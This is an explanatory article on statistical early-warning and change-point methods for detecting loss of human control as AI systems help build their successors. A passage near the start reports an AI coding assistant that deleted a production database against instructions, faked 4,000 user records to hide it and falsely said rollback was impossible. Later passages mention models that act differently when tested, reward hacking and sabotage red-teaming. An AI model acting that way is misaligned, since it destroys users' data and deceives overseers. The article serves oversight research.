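# Statistical early warning of loss of control during automated AI research

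## The shift in question and what a warning must do

Statistical early warning of loss of control is a proposed way to monitor AI systems that help to build their own successors. A developer or an outside monitor records some feature of the systems' behaviour, such as how often a model breaks rules in tests. Analysing that record statistically should help them judge whether the systems are nearing or have already entered a state that people cannot correct. Ecologists and climate scientists already use such methods to look for signs that a lake or an ice sheet is losing stability before it changes state, and engineers have long run continuous tests on production lines to detect when a machine has slipped out of adjustment.

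*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the worry about AI to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still more intelligent machines. The idea remained abstract for decades, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research have made it plausible, and that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out. A warning method needs at least a rough account of what would change, in what order, and what anyone could measure along the way.

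### One self-improvement cycle

In a self-improvement cycle, an AI system helps produce a changed version of itself or its successor, which then does the next cycle. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which the system proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates the changes without human involvement. In current practice, people and AI systems share these steps.

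The round starts with a proposal, such as a new way of filtering training data or a change to the reward that a model receives in training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems can already predict which of two research ideas will score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. To implement the proposal, a researcher or an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps on its own) writes and debugs the code and collects or generates the data. The team then evaluates the change in small experiments and drops it if the results disappoint. Otherwise, the change goes into a full training run, which people and software monitor for faults. Finally, the developer tests the new model and decides whether to adopt it. If the developer adopts it, the new model does the proposing and coding in the next round.

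A fault can pass from one model to the next through this loop. A model that has learned to cheat on tests might write test code that lets its successor cheat too, or generate training data that teaches its successor to cheat. The experts Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consulted included attempts to influence future models' training data in one of the patterns that concerned them most.

AI systems now do much of the work in the middle of the cycle. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from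 a high-level instruction while people supervise; Claude ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Adoption therefore remains a human decision, so it is the obvious point in the cycle for an alarm to have an effect.

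### Capability, behaviour and control

Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that "the human operator is no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. This definition requires both a breach of the constraints and people's inability to stop, contain or undo what the system does.

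Some definitions drop the second condition. A US Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to human instruction or deviates from established rules. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and falsely told people that they could not roll the database back. They found out anyway and contained the damage. The incident fits the bill's wording because the assistant broke its limits, but it does not meet the institute's definition because people could still correct the assistant.

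Discussions of self-improvement often conflate three changes: faster growth in capability, a change in how the models behave, and a loss of people's ability to correct them. Capability can grow faster while behaviour and control stay the same. Ginns and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. That finding by itself is not evidence that the models have become harder to correct. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) likewise writes that crossing the threshold of self-improvement is not dangerous by itself, and that the feared scenario also involves rogue agents and a lack of human control.

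Control can also weaken while the models' behaviour stays the same. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls this "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the systems seem reliable or because nobody has time to check them. A monitor that recorded only the models' behaviour would show no change.

Behaviour is the easiest of these to measure for a warning. Testers can give an old model and a new one the same tasks and compare how often each breaks a stated rule. Control is harder to measure because it depends on what would happen if people tried to intervene, which a developer mostly learns by trying. A successful shutdown drill shows that staff could shut down that model under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, or about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

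The nearest thing to a direct measurement is what Chan and colleagues call an oversight red-teaming experiment. Testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results inside a sealed copy of the research environment, and report the percentage of these attempts that the developer's oversight catches. The percentage helps assess the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a system would attempt sabotage without instructions, and the artificial setting may itself change what the system does. Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour that departs from what their developers intend) could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also concedes a more basic difficulty, which is that the tools to detect this may be impossible to build.

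Statistical warning is therefore indirect. The data describe behaviour, and somebody has to argue separately that a given change in behaviour threatens control.

### Anticipating a shift and detecting one that has begun

A regime shift is a lasting change in how a system behaves. If successive models break rules in 1%, 2%, 1%, 5% and 1% of tests, the 5% was a passing fluctuation. If the rates are instead 1%, 2%, 1%, 5%, 6% and 5%, the fourth model probably marked a shift. An observer who has seen only the first four rates cannot tell which of the two is happening.

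There are two ways to get around this. One is to anticipate the shift from an early-warning signal, a statistic that should change before the shift happens. This requires a theory of what precedes a shift. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its stable state loses stability. The other way is to detect the shift soon after it starts with a change-point test, a test of whether the process behind the data has changed. Detection needs only a good description of normal behaviour, but the alarm comes after the behaviour has changed.

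A late alarm of that kind may still leave time to act. Suppose behaviour shifts at cycle 10, a test raises the alarm at cycle 12, and people would lose the ability to correct the system at cycle 15. The detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm, is two cycles, and three cycles remain before the loss of control. An early-warning signal at cycle 7 would have given a lead time of three cycles before the shift and left eight before the loss of control. If the shift and the loss of control came in the same cycle, however, detecting the shift would be too late, and only anticipating it could help.

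We don't know how much time would separate the two. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. They base this mainly on interviews, simulated crises and four closed-door discussions among experts, and they acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. Gradual change would give a detection method time to work, but it can also stay within the data's normal variation for many cycles.

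An alarm can go wrong in two ways, as the following table shows.

| | A regime shift is approaching or has begun | No regime shift is approaching or has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct warning, useful only if enough time remains to act | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering the threshold for an alarm produces fewer misses and more false alarms. When shifts are rare, most alarms will be false even from a good monitor. Suppose a shift approaches in 20 out of every 1,000 cycles, and the monitor catches 90% of these while raising a false alarm in 10% of the quiet cycles. It would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six would be genuine. A developer that halts an expensive training run at each alarm would be under strong pressure to start ignoring the alarms.

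The false-alarm rate is also easier to estimate than the miss rate. A developer can estimate false alarms from ordinary cycles, provided that those cycles really were ordinary. Estimating misses would require a record of real shifts towards loss of control, and no such record exists, so any figure has to come from simulations, small experiments or other kinds of system.

### What to record in each cycle

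The most obvious quantity to measure is how often a model breaks rules in tests. Many developers and outside organisations already run evaluations for sabotage, deception and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). Chan and colleagues rate this measurement as highly feasible, but warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so the tests may understate the problem. The worst case for a warning system is an error that grows from one model to the next, because the measured rate could then fall while the true rate rose.

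Another candidate is the share of AI-written changes that human reviewers reverse. It comes from real work, which makes it harder to game than a test, but it can stay flat while defects rise because it also depends on how many defects reviewers catch. If a fraction *d* of changes is defective and reviewers catch a fraction *q* of the defects, the share they reverse is roughly *d* × *q*. With 4% of changes defective and half of the defects caught, reviewers reverse 2% of changes. If the defect rate doubles to 8% and overstretched reviewers catch only a quarter of the defects, they still reverse 2%.

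This ambiguity already affects published figures. Anthropic reports that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude during tasks at a steadily falling rate over the year to mid-2026, and treats the fall as evidence that the code works. Better code is probably the main reason, since success on fixed coding tasks rose over the same period. But Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and less attentive review would also lower the rate. It found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs.

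As a partial remedy, Chan and colleagues propose reviewing AI-generated code and analyses at a later date, counting the defects, and reporting them separately for each level of oversight. A rise in defects at a constant level of oversight is much harder to explain away. They would also count real incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research, for example by hiding misbehaviour, though a developer must first define what counts as an incident and build a way to detect one.

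Disagreement between evaluators is a less direct measure. If two evaluators who used to agree about most outputs begin to disagree, the new model may be producing work that their criteria do not cover. The measure depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. If both are versions of the same AI model, they may miss the same problems, and their continued agreement would then offer little reassurance.

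### Many measurements, few cycles

Developers have enormous amounts of data about each model but very few models to compare. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents, and its real-time monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, according to IT之家. That makes at least 21,000 blocked actions in a month. If the blocks were independent events, the random error in the count would be under 1%. They are surely not independent, since a single badly configured agent could trigger hundreds, but the estimate would still be good. However, the figure is only one data point in any series that runs from model to model.

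A series with one value per model version is short. Anthropic's chart of successful coding sessions covers six model versions, one of which is an earlier internal form of another, and its comparison of research judgement covers nine. Many early-warning methods rely on the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value in a series and the value just before it. For an uncorrelated series of *n* values, its standard error is roughly 1/√*n*, which for nine models is 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 would be smaller than one standard error, so it could not be distinguished from noise. Running more tests on each model would make each value more precise but would not add values to the series.

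A monitor could instead follow one model day by day and collect hundreds of data points. That series might well reveal trouble in the deployed system, though Anthropic cautions that changes in workload cause short-term fluctuations in its own success rates. But daily data on one model describe how that model responds to its tasks and surroundings. A fault that grows through self-improvement passes from a model to its successor, so detecting its growth requires a comparison across cycles.

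Comparison across cycles also requires the measurement to stay the same, but AI tests quickly become too easy. Chan and colleagues note that by early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Scores near the maximum hardly vary, so a method that looks for rising variance can't work on them. Replacing the test creates a jump in the series that is unrelated to any change in the model. A developer can avoid this by running the old and new tests side by side on several models, or by keeping older models available and running each new test on them.

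## Theory of critical slowing down and its application to self-improvement

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Suppose that a developer's models normally break rules in 2% of tests, and that a contaminated batch of training data raises one model's rate to 4%. If filtering and review remove half of the excess in each self-improvement cycle, the next three models will break rules in 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% of tests. If they remove only a tenth of it, the rates will be 3.8%, 3.6% and 3.5%. The normal rate is 2% in both cases, but in the second, slightly weaker safeguards might not bring the rate back down at all. Early-warning methods depend on detecting slower recovery while the average rate still looks normal.

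### A disturbed equilibrium

Let *x* be the distance between a system's present state and its stable state, or equilibrium. In the simplest case the system returns at a speed proportional to that distance:

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*

Here *k* is the recovery rate. Without further shocks, a disturbance shrinks to a fraction e^(−*kt*) of its original size after a time *t*. An observer who takes measurements at intervals of Δ*t* therefore finds that each value keeps a fraction φ = e^(−*k*Δ*t*) of the one before. Real systems also receive new shocks all the time, so the measured series follows

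*x*(next) = φ · *x*(now) + shock

If the shocks are independent of one another, φ is also the lag-1 autocorrelation. As *k* falls towards zero, φ rises towards 1.

The variance follows from the same equation. Each new shock has variance *s*² and is independent of the current value, so the variance of the next value is φ² times the current variance plus *s*². In a stable system the variance *V* is constant, so *V* = φ²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − φ²).

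| φ | Intervals for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 *s*² | 1.15 *s* |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 *s*² | 2.3 *s* |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 *s*² | 7.1 *s* |

Slower recovery raises both the variance and the autocorrelation φ, but other things can change them too. If the shocks become larger, the variance rises but φ does not change. If successive shocks resemble each other, φ rises even if recovery is no slower. Measurement error lowers the measured φ. For example, a rate of 2% estimated from 1,000 tests has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. If the true rates also have a standard deviation of 0.44 points across models, the measured autocorrelation will be half the true one, so a worrying value of 0.9 would be measured as 0.45 and seem harmless. A developer can reduce this error by running more tests on each model.

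The sampling interval also matters, because φ depends on *k*Δ*t*. If a system's recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per day, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.61 in daily measurements, which a long enough series would reveal. In weekly measurements it rises only from 0.001 to 0.03, which is too small a change to notice. Very frequent sampling has the opposite effect and pushes φ towards 1. Radhakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities*, measured the pressure in a gas burner 10,000 times a second and found an autocorrelation of about 0.8 even in safe operation. It climbed to about 1 as the burner began to oscillate weakly, so it could not rise further before the second, more violent shift.

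### Why recovery slows before some shifts

The 2009 review *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, brought this theory to a wide scientific audience. Dakos (2011) includes it as a chapter of the thesis *Expecting the Unexpected*. The review's standard case is a shift like the one a shallow lake can undergo from clear to murky water. Underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. As nutrients wash in, the lake stays clear until the plants can no longer keep it that way, and then it turns murky. Reducing the nutrients to just below the level at which this happened does not bring the plants back, because murky water now keeps them from growing.

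A common picture of this is a ball in a valley, with a second valley beyond a ridge. Worsening conditions make the first valley shallower and flatter until it vanishes and the ball rolls into the second. On a flat valley floor a ball that has been nudged returns slowly. Mathematicians call the point where the valley vanishes a fold bifurcation: a stable equilibrium (the valley floor) and an unstable one (the ridge) meet and annihilate each other. Close to a fold, every smooth system of this kind behaves, after a change of variables, like

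d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *x*²

where *m* is the margin left before the fold. The valley floor lies at *x* = √*m* and the ridge at −√*m*. For a small displacement from the floor, the recovery rate is 2√*m*, which reaches zero exactly when the floor disappears.

Because of the square root, most of the slowing comes late. If a system starts at φ = 0.5 and its margin shrinks at a steady pace, it reaches φ = 0.7 about 74% of the way to the fold and φ = 0.9 only at about 98%. Scheffer and colleagues point out that in many models the slowing begins far from the threshold. That is true here too, but the early rise in φ is small, and detecting it takes a lot of data.

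### The standard procedure

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the usual steps and tried them on a simulated stock of grazed plants. They raised the grazing rate evenly over 1,000 time steps. The stock collapsed at about step 970, shortly after the rate passed the fold.

The first step is to remove the trend. In a steadily rising series, each value resembles the one before, so the autocorrelation is high however fast the system recovers. Dakos and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the data and kept the differences from it. A curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that indicate slowing down. With the curves that followed the data most closely, the standard deviation appeared to fall as the collapse approached.

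They then calculated the autocorrelation in a sliding window over the 970 steps before the collapse, first for steps 1 to 485, then for steps 2 to 486, and so on to the end. This produced a series of autocorrelation values, whose trend they measured with Kendall's tau. Tau compares every pair of values in a series. It is 1 if the later value is always higher, −1 if it is always lower, and around 0 if there is no trend. For the autocorrelation, tau was 0.94.

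To interpret that number, one has to know how often a stable system would produce it. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their observations, so the indicator can drift up or down for long stretches by chance. The standard significance test for tau assumes independent values. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, warn that with enough data the test will give a significant result for a trend whether or not there is a signal. One of their simulations of a stable system had a tau of 0.7.

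The remedy is a null model, which describes how the system would fluctuate if no transition were approaching. Dakos and colleagues fitted such a model to their detrended data, simulated 1,000 series from it and calculated tau for each. At most one in 1,000 had an autocorrelation trend as strong as the real one. About 7% had a standard deviation trend as strong as the real one, so that result would miss the customary 5% threshold, even though the system was about to collapse and the series was far longer than most.

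This demonstration also relied on hindsight, since the analysts cut the series just before the collapse. Real-time monitoring would have to repeat the test as data arrived, because the time of any collapse would not be known in advance. Each repetition would raise the overall chance of a false alarm unless the threshold were adjusted for repeated testing.

### How many observations a warning needs

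A simple calculation shows how much data the autocorrelation requires. When a developer estimates φ from *n* observations, the standard error is roughly √((1 − φ²)/*n*). Suppose that φ is known to be 0.5 in normal times and that the monitor should notice a rise to 0.7. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. On the normal curve these correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, which together must fit into the gap of 0.2:

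*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √0.75 + 0.842 × √0.51) / 0.2]² ≈ 103

So it needs about 100 observations, and would raise the alarm at an estimate above 0.64. That assumes that the normal value is known exactly. If the monitor has to estimate it from an earlier window, the errors of both windows count, and the requirement becomes

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √1.5 + 0.842 × √1.26) / 0.2]² ≈ 219

or about 220 observations in each of two windows that do not overlap. Variance is no shortcut. The same rise in φ increases it by 47%, and a similar calculation gives about 170 observations against a known baseline, provided that the size of the shocks has not changed in the meantime.

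The longest series that Anthropic has charted covers nine model versions. With only nine values, the alarm threshold would be about 0.97, and the monitor would catch a true rise in φ to 0.7 only about one time in eight. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the approximation is crude for so few values and estimates of φ from short series tend to be too low.

The trend tests do no better on realistic amounts of data. Boettiger and Hastings used data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and simulated 500 series from each model. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the stable series would trigger it, and counted how many of the series approaching a fold also triggered it.

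| Data behind the simulations | Observations | Caught by the trend in variance | Caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A method that detects 5% of collapses with a 5% false-alarm rate is no better than chance. Making the method more sensitive does not solve the problem. In the ice-core simulations, detecting 90% of the collapses with the variance test also produced false alarms in 93% of the stable series.

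The last column comes from a different method, which fits both models to each series and measures how much better the data agree with the model in which the margin shrinks steadily. This makes fuller use of the data, but only because it assumes the form of the shift in advance. The simulated series had exactly that form, so the figures are a best case. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, likewise argue that building knowledge of a system's structure into the test can reduce the data it needs. Ecologists have such knowledge of lakes and fisheries, but nobody has a comparable model of how faults pass from one AI system to its successor.

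### Shifts that come unannounced

Slowing down precedes a shift only if the system moves gradually towards the point where its equilibrium vanishes. A single large shock can push the system into a different state while its equilibrium is still highly stable. Scheffer and colleagues list such shocks, along with fast and permanent changes in outside conditions, as reasons why a shift can occur without warning. An AI developer would make a change of the second kind by replacing the whole reward scheme between one model and the next. The earlier models could have shown no slowing in their recovery from disturbances.

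Early-warning signals can miss even a continuous change if it happens too fast. If conditions deteriorate faster than the system responds, slower recovery has no time to show up in the data, and Dakos and colleagues exclude such cases from what the signals can detect. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* argues that a fast change can even trigger the shift before conditions reach the threshold at which a slow change would trigger it.

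Random fluctuations may also add up to a shift. How much warning they leave depends on their strength relative to the height of the ridge. For the fold equation above, with random noise of strength *w*, a standard approximation puts the average time before the system escapes at (π/√*m*) · exp(8*m*^(3/2)/3*w*²). With strong noise (*w* = 0.5), this time drops from more than 100,000 units at a margin of 1 to about 190 at a margin of 0.5, when the recovery rate is still 71% of its original value. Weak noise (*w* = 0.1) leaves a much clearer warning, because the escape time falls to a similar level, about 280 units, only when the margin is 0.05 and the recovery rate has fallen to 22%.

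Physicists distinguish first-order transitions, such as water freezing, from second-order ones, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms, and they associate slowing down with the second kind. Ecological collapses look like the first kind because the system jumps suddenly between two distinct states, so *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) calls it paradoxical that slowing down should precede them. In a first-order transition, the shallower of two valleys becomes the deeper one. Neither valley has to flatten for this to happen, so if the system moves across as soon as the other valley is deeper, recovery need not slow down beforehand. But a system can also stay in the shallower valley, as very pure water can remain liquid below its freezing point. If conditions keep worsening and noise does not carry the system across first,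 that valley eventually flattens and disappears at the fold, which physicists call the spinodal point. First-order transitions can therefore give warning, depending on when the system leaves its old valley.

Hastings and Wysham (2010) argue in *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* that many ecological systems do not fit the picture of a smooth valley, because strong nonlinear effects combine with a variable environment. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) describe one of their examples in *Early warning signals*, a food chain of three species spread over six patches of habitat. The populations fluctuate chaotically but persist until a small increase in environmental variability wipes out the top predator. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as that point approaches. In another model, by the ecologist Sebastian Schreiber, the variance of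 a prey population falls before the collapse while its autocorrelation rises, so a monitor that required both to rise would not raise an alarm.

A developer could also watch the wrong variable. Boettiger and colleagues discuss a model with young fish, adult fish and predators, in which a fold does lie ahead. The warning appeared only when random shocks hit the young fish, and then only in the numbers of young fish. When the same shocks hit all three groups, it did not appear. Rule-breaking rates, reversed code changes and disagreement between evaluators could also differ in whether they show a warning, and no theory yet predicts which would slow down first.

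Past shifts are a poor guide to how often warnings occur, because the way researchers select them can create the signal. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems under constant conditions and picked out the rare runs that had shifted by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these shifts, because a system that shifts by chance must first move a long way in one direction, which raises both statistics. Their *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that large movements of this kind produce the same pattern even if the system then returns to normal. A chance run of three or four bad models would therefore produce a convincing signal of instability in a developer's data, whatever happened next.

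### Slowing down before harmless changes

The opposite error, a false alarm, can occur because slow recovery is a sign of sensitivity in general. Suppose the equilibrium depends on an outside condition *c*, such as the amount of grazing, and let *p* be the push on the system per unit of a small increase in *c*. The equilibrium shifts by *p*/*k* per unit of *c*, the distance at which the pull back balances the push. A small *k*, which makes recovery slow, therefore also makes the shift large. Any system that is about to respond steeply to its conditions will recover slowly, whether the response is a jump or a smooth change that reverses along the same path when conditions improve.

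Sonia Kéfi and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this with a model of a grazed population that has no fold. The population declines smoothly as grazing increases. Boettiger and colleagues report that variance and autocorrelation still rise during the decline, then fall once the steep part is over. With a fold, both measures would form a sharp peak instead of a rounded one, but an observer may be unable to tell which is coming while they are still rising. A population that dwindles gradually to extinction also slows down, and so does a system that passes from a steady state into small, regular oscillations.

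Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the user wanted to know. A developer might want to know that rule-breaking had become sensitive to small changes in the training data. But if the rate would go from 2% to 3% and return as soon as someone restored the old data, the alarm would not have been a sign of a lasting shift, let alone a loss of control. This problem also matters outside simulations. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* sorts observed changes in lakes by whether theory predicts slowing down before them, and concludes that the signals are of limited use there.

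### Burtsev's model of self-improvement

This theory assumes an equilibrium, but the capability of AI systems keeps growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) avoids this problem by studying small departures from a path of growth. For example, if a lucky discovery puts a developer slightly ahead of the path, the paper examines whether that lead shrinks or grows over the following cycles.

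Burtsev measures capability, written *C* here, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. It grows according to

d*C*/d*t* = *r* · *f*(*C*(*t*)) · exp[Φ(*C*(*t* − τ))]

The factor *r* is the baseline productivity of research, which people and computing power supply. The factor *f* declines as the easier discoveries run out. The last factor is AI's contribution to research. It depends on capability a time τ earlier, because an improvement must pass through training, testing and deployment before it speeds up work on a successor.

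For a small lead *y* over the path, this becomes

d*y*/d*t* = −*v*σ · *y*(*t*) + *vg* · *y*(*t* − τ)

where *v* is the speed at which capability is growing. The hardening rate σ is the proportional loss of research productivity for each further unit of capability, and the gain *g* is the proportional increase that AI assistance returns. Burtsev splits *g* into a potential gain *a* and the fraction χ of it that survives evaluation, integration and deployment. The lead shrinks through the first term and feeds itself through the second. Which of them wins depends on the reproduction number

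*R* = *g*/σ = χ*a*/σ

Suppose that one unit of capability could raise research productivity by 3.6 on this scale, that half of this gain survives the pipeline, and that hardening lowers productivity by 2. Then *R* is 1.8/2 = 0.9, and leads shrink from cycle to cycle until they disappear. If *R* were above 1, they would grow. More computing power or more researchers increase *v*, which speeds up the whole process but leaves *R* unchanged because *v* multiplies both terms. The speed of progress therefore does not by itself establish whether *R* exceeds 1.

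At the threshold the recovery rate passes smoothly through zero, so in principle critical slowing down precedes it. Burtsev's approximation for the growth rate λ of a small lead near the threshold is

λ ≈ *v*σ(*R* − 1) / (1 + *v*σ*R*τ)

When *R* is below 1, λ is negative, and the recovery time, 1/|λ|, is how long a lead takes to shrink to 37% of its size. Burtsev starts the simulations with *v* = 1/24 per year, σ = 2 and τ = half a year, so *v*σ is 1/12 per year. At *R* = 0.9 this gives λ ≈ −0.0080 per year and a recovery time of about 125 years. The pace is slow because Burtsev assumes that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050 without feedback, an assumption taken from expert surveys and described as illustrative. A developer whose AI already leads about a quarter of its research may progress much faster. If *v*σ is 2 per year, 24 times Burtsev's starting value, and *R* is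 still 0.9, then λ is −0.2/1.9 ≈ −0.105 per year and the recovery time is 9.5 years.

### What a few cycles could reveal

The next table converts recovery times into the autocorrelation a monitor would find with one measurement per half-year cycle. The values for *R* = 0.5 come from the full equation, since the approximation holds only near the threshold.

| *R* | Recovery time if *v*σ = 1/12 | φ per cycle | Recovery time if *v*σ = 2 | φ per cycle |
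|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years | 0.980 | 1.6 years | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 125 years | 0.996 | 9.5 years | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 1,250 years | 0.9996 | 100 years | 0.995 |

On the slow path, φ is close to 1 long before there is any danger. By the same rough calculation as before, distinguishing *R* = 0.5 from *R* = 0.9 would take more than 600 cycles (300 years) on the slow path and about 40 cycles (20 years) on the fast path. A developer with nine models at half-year intervals has only four years of history. In that time, a disturbance with a recovery time of 9.5 years would lose only a third of its size, so it would look like part of the trend and detrending would remove it.

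Faster research helps only up to a point, because however large *v* becomes, an improvement cannot feed back until the next model. In the limit, each lead is *R* times the lead one cycle earlier, so φ equals *R*. Even with this signal, the clearest the model allows, the monitor would need about 100 cycles to detect that *R* has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, as calculated earlier. Weekly cycles would supply these in two years, but *R* would have to stay nearly constant during that time, and in Burtsev's own scenarios it does not.

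Only one of the four scenarios crosses the threshold from below. Its *R* starts at 0.75, since the potential gain is 3, half of it survives and hardening is 2. As AI systems improve, more of the gain survives, and by Burtsev's equations *R* reaches 1 after a little less than three years, or fewer than six cycles. The recovery time at the starting point is about 50 years, so conditions would change many times faster than the system recovers. Early-warning signals fail under such fast forcing. The equation for small leads also assumes that *R* changes slowly, so the recovery times here are only a guide. In the two scenarios with stronger feedback, *R* starts above the threshold, at 1.5 and 3.75, so there is no approach to observe. In the remaining scenario, *R* never reaches 1.

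Crossing the line might not be noticeable either. With *v*σ = 2 and *R* = 1.05, a small lead takes about 14 years to double, so Burtsev expects a system that has only just crossed to look like ordinary acceleration. A single developer could also miss the crossing if it happened between companies. If two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.6 from their own work and each gains 0.5 from the other's published advances, their joint *R* is 1.1, but neither would find an *R* above 1 in its own loop.

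Measuring recovery from a small, deliberate disturbance is a better use of the theory than waiting for a long series. Scheffer and colleagues note that this recovery rate is the most direct indicator, and in the desert models of Dakos's thesis it was the only one that worked throughout. A developer could add a known fault to the training data in a sealed, small-scale copy of its research process, train successors with and without it, and compare them. Having many tests per model does help here. If the fault raised rule-breaking by two percentage points in the first model, 100,000 tests on each successor would measure the fraction of that increase passed on with a standard error of about 0.04. Differences between training runs would add to the error, so the developer would need several runs of each kind, and a small copy may not behave like the full process. Even so, the experiment could produce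 an estimate in weeks that passive observation would need decades to match. Burtsev similarly recommends measuring the parts of *R* directly rather than inferring *R* from a curve of benchmark scores.

However, *R* describes the growth of capability, and the model has no term for whether people can correct the systems. Human control affects *R* only through the fraction χ. If slow human review holds back AI-written improvements, relaxing it raises χ and therefore *R*, but also lets more faults through. A warning of loss of control would need to track those faults by estimating how much of one model's excess misbehaviour its successor inherits.

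## Sequential change-point tests and their measured false alarms

A developer that cannot anticipate a shift may still detect it soon after it begins by using a change-point test. The classic one is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in a 1954 paper on continuous inspection. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that such tests should become standard tools for deployed language models, whose reliability, refusals or safety can shift after an update.

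### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose a model normally breaks rules in 1% of test episodes, and the developer wants to know soon if the rate rises to 3%. After each episode, the developer divides the probability of the result at a 3% rate by its probability at a 1% rate. This ratio is 3 for a rule-break and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for a clean episode. Its natural logarithm, called the log-likelihood ratio, is 1.10 for a rule-break and −0.0204 for a clean episode.

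The test adds these numbers to a running score *S*, which it resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + log-likelihood ratio)

The test raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. A single rule-break lifts the score from 0 to 1.10, and about 54 clean episodes bring it back. The test resets the score to 0 whenever it would turn negative, because the score tends to fall while the rate is normal. Without the reset, 10,000 ordinary episodes would take the score to about −92, and a real increase in the rate would have to raise it from there to *h* before triggering an alarm.

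If the threshold is 9.21, the score reaches it after about 700 episodes at the higher rate. Those episodes contain about 21 rule-breaks, which add 23.1 points, while the clean episodes subtract 13.9. At the normal rate, 700 episodes contain about seven rule-breaks, which add 7.7 points, while the clean episodes subtract 14.1, so the score keeps returning to zero.

### Detection delay and average run length

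The threshold in this example is the natural logarithm of 10,000. With that threshold, the average run length is at least 10,000: if nothing has changed, at least 10,000 episodes pass on average before a false alarm. The detection delay depends on how fast the score climbs after a change. At the higher rate, each episode adds an average of 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132 points. Statisticians call this average the information per observation, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and measure it in units called nats. It gives the approximation

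detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per observation

For the rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 9.21/0.0132, or about 700 episodes. The table shows the results for other changes, each with a test tuned to that change.

| Rule-breaking rises from 1% to | Information per episode (nats) | Delay with one false alarm per 10,000 episodes | Delay with one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
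| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 8,400 | 12,600 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 3,530 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 | 1,050 |
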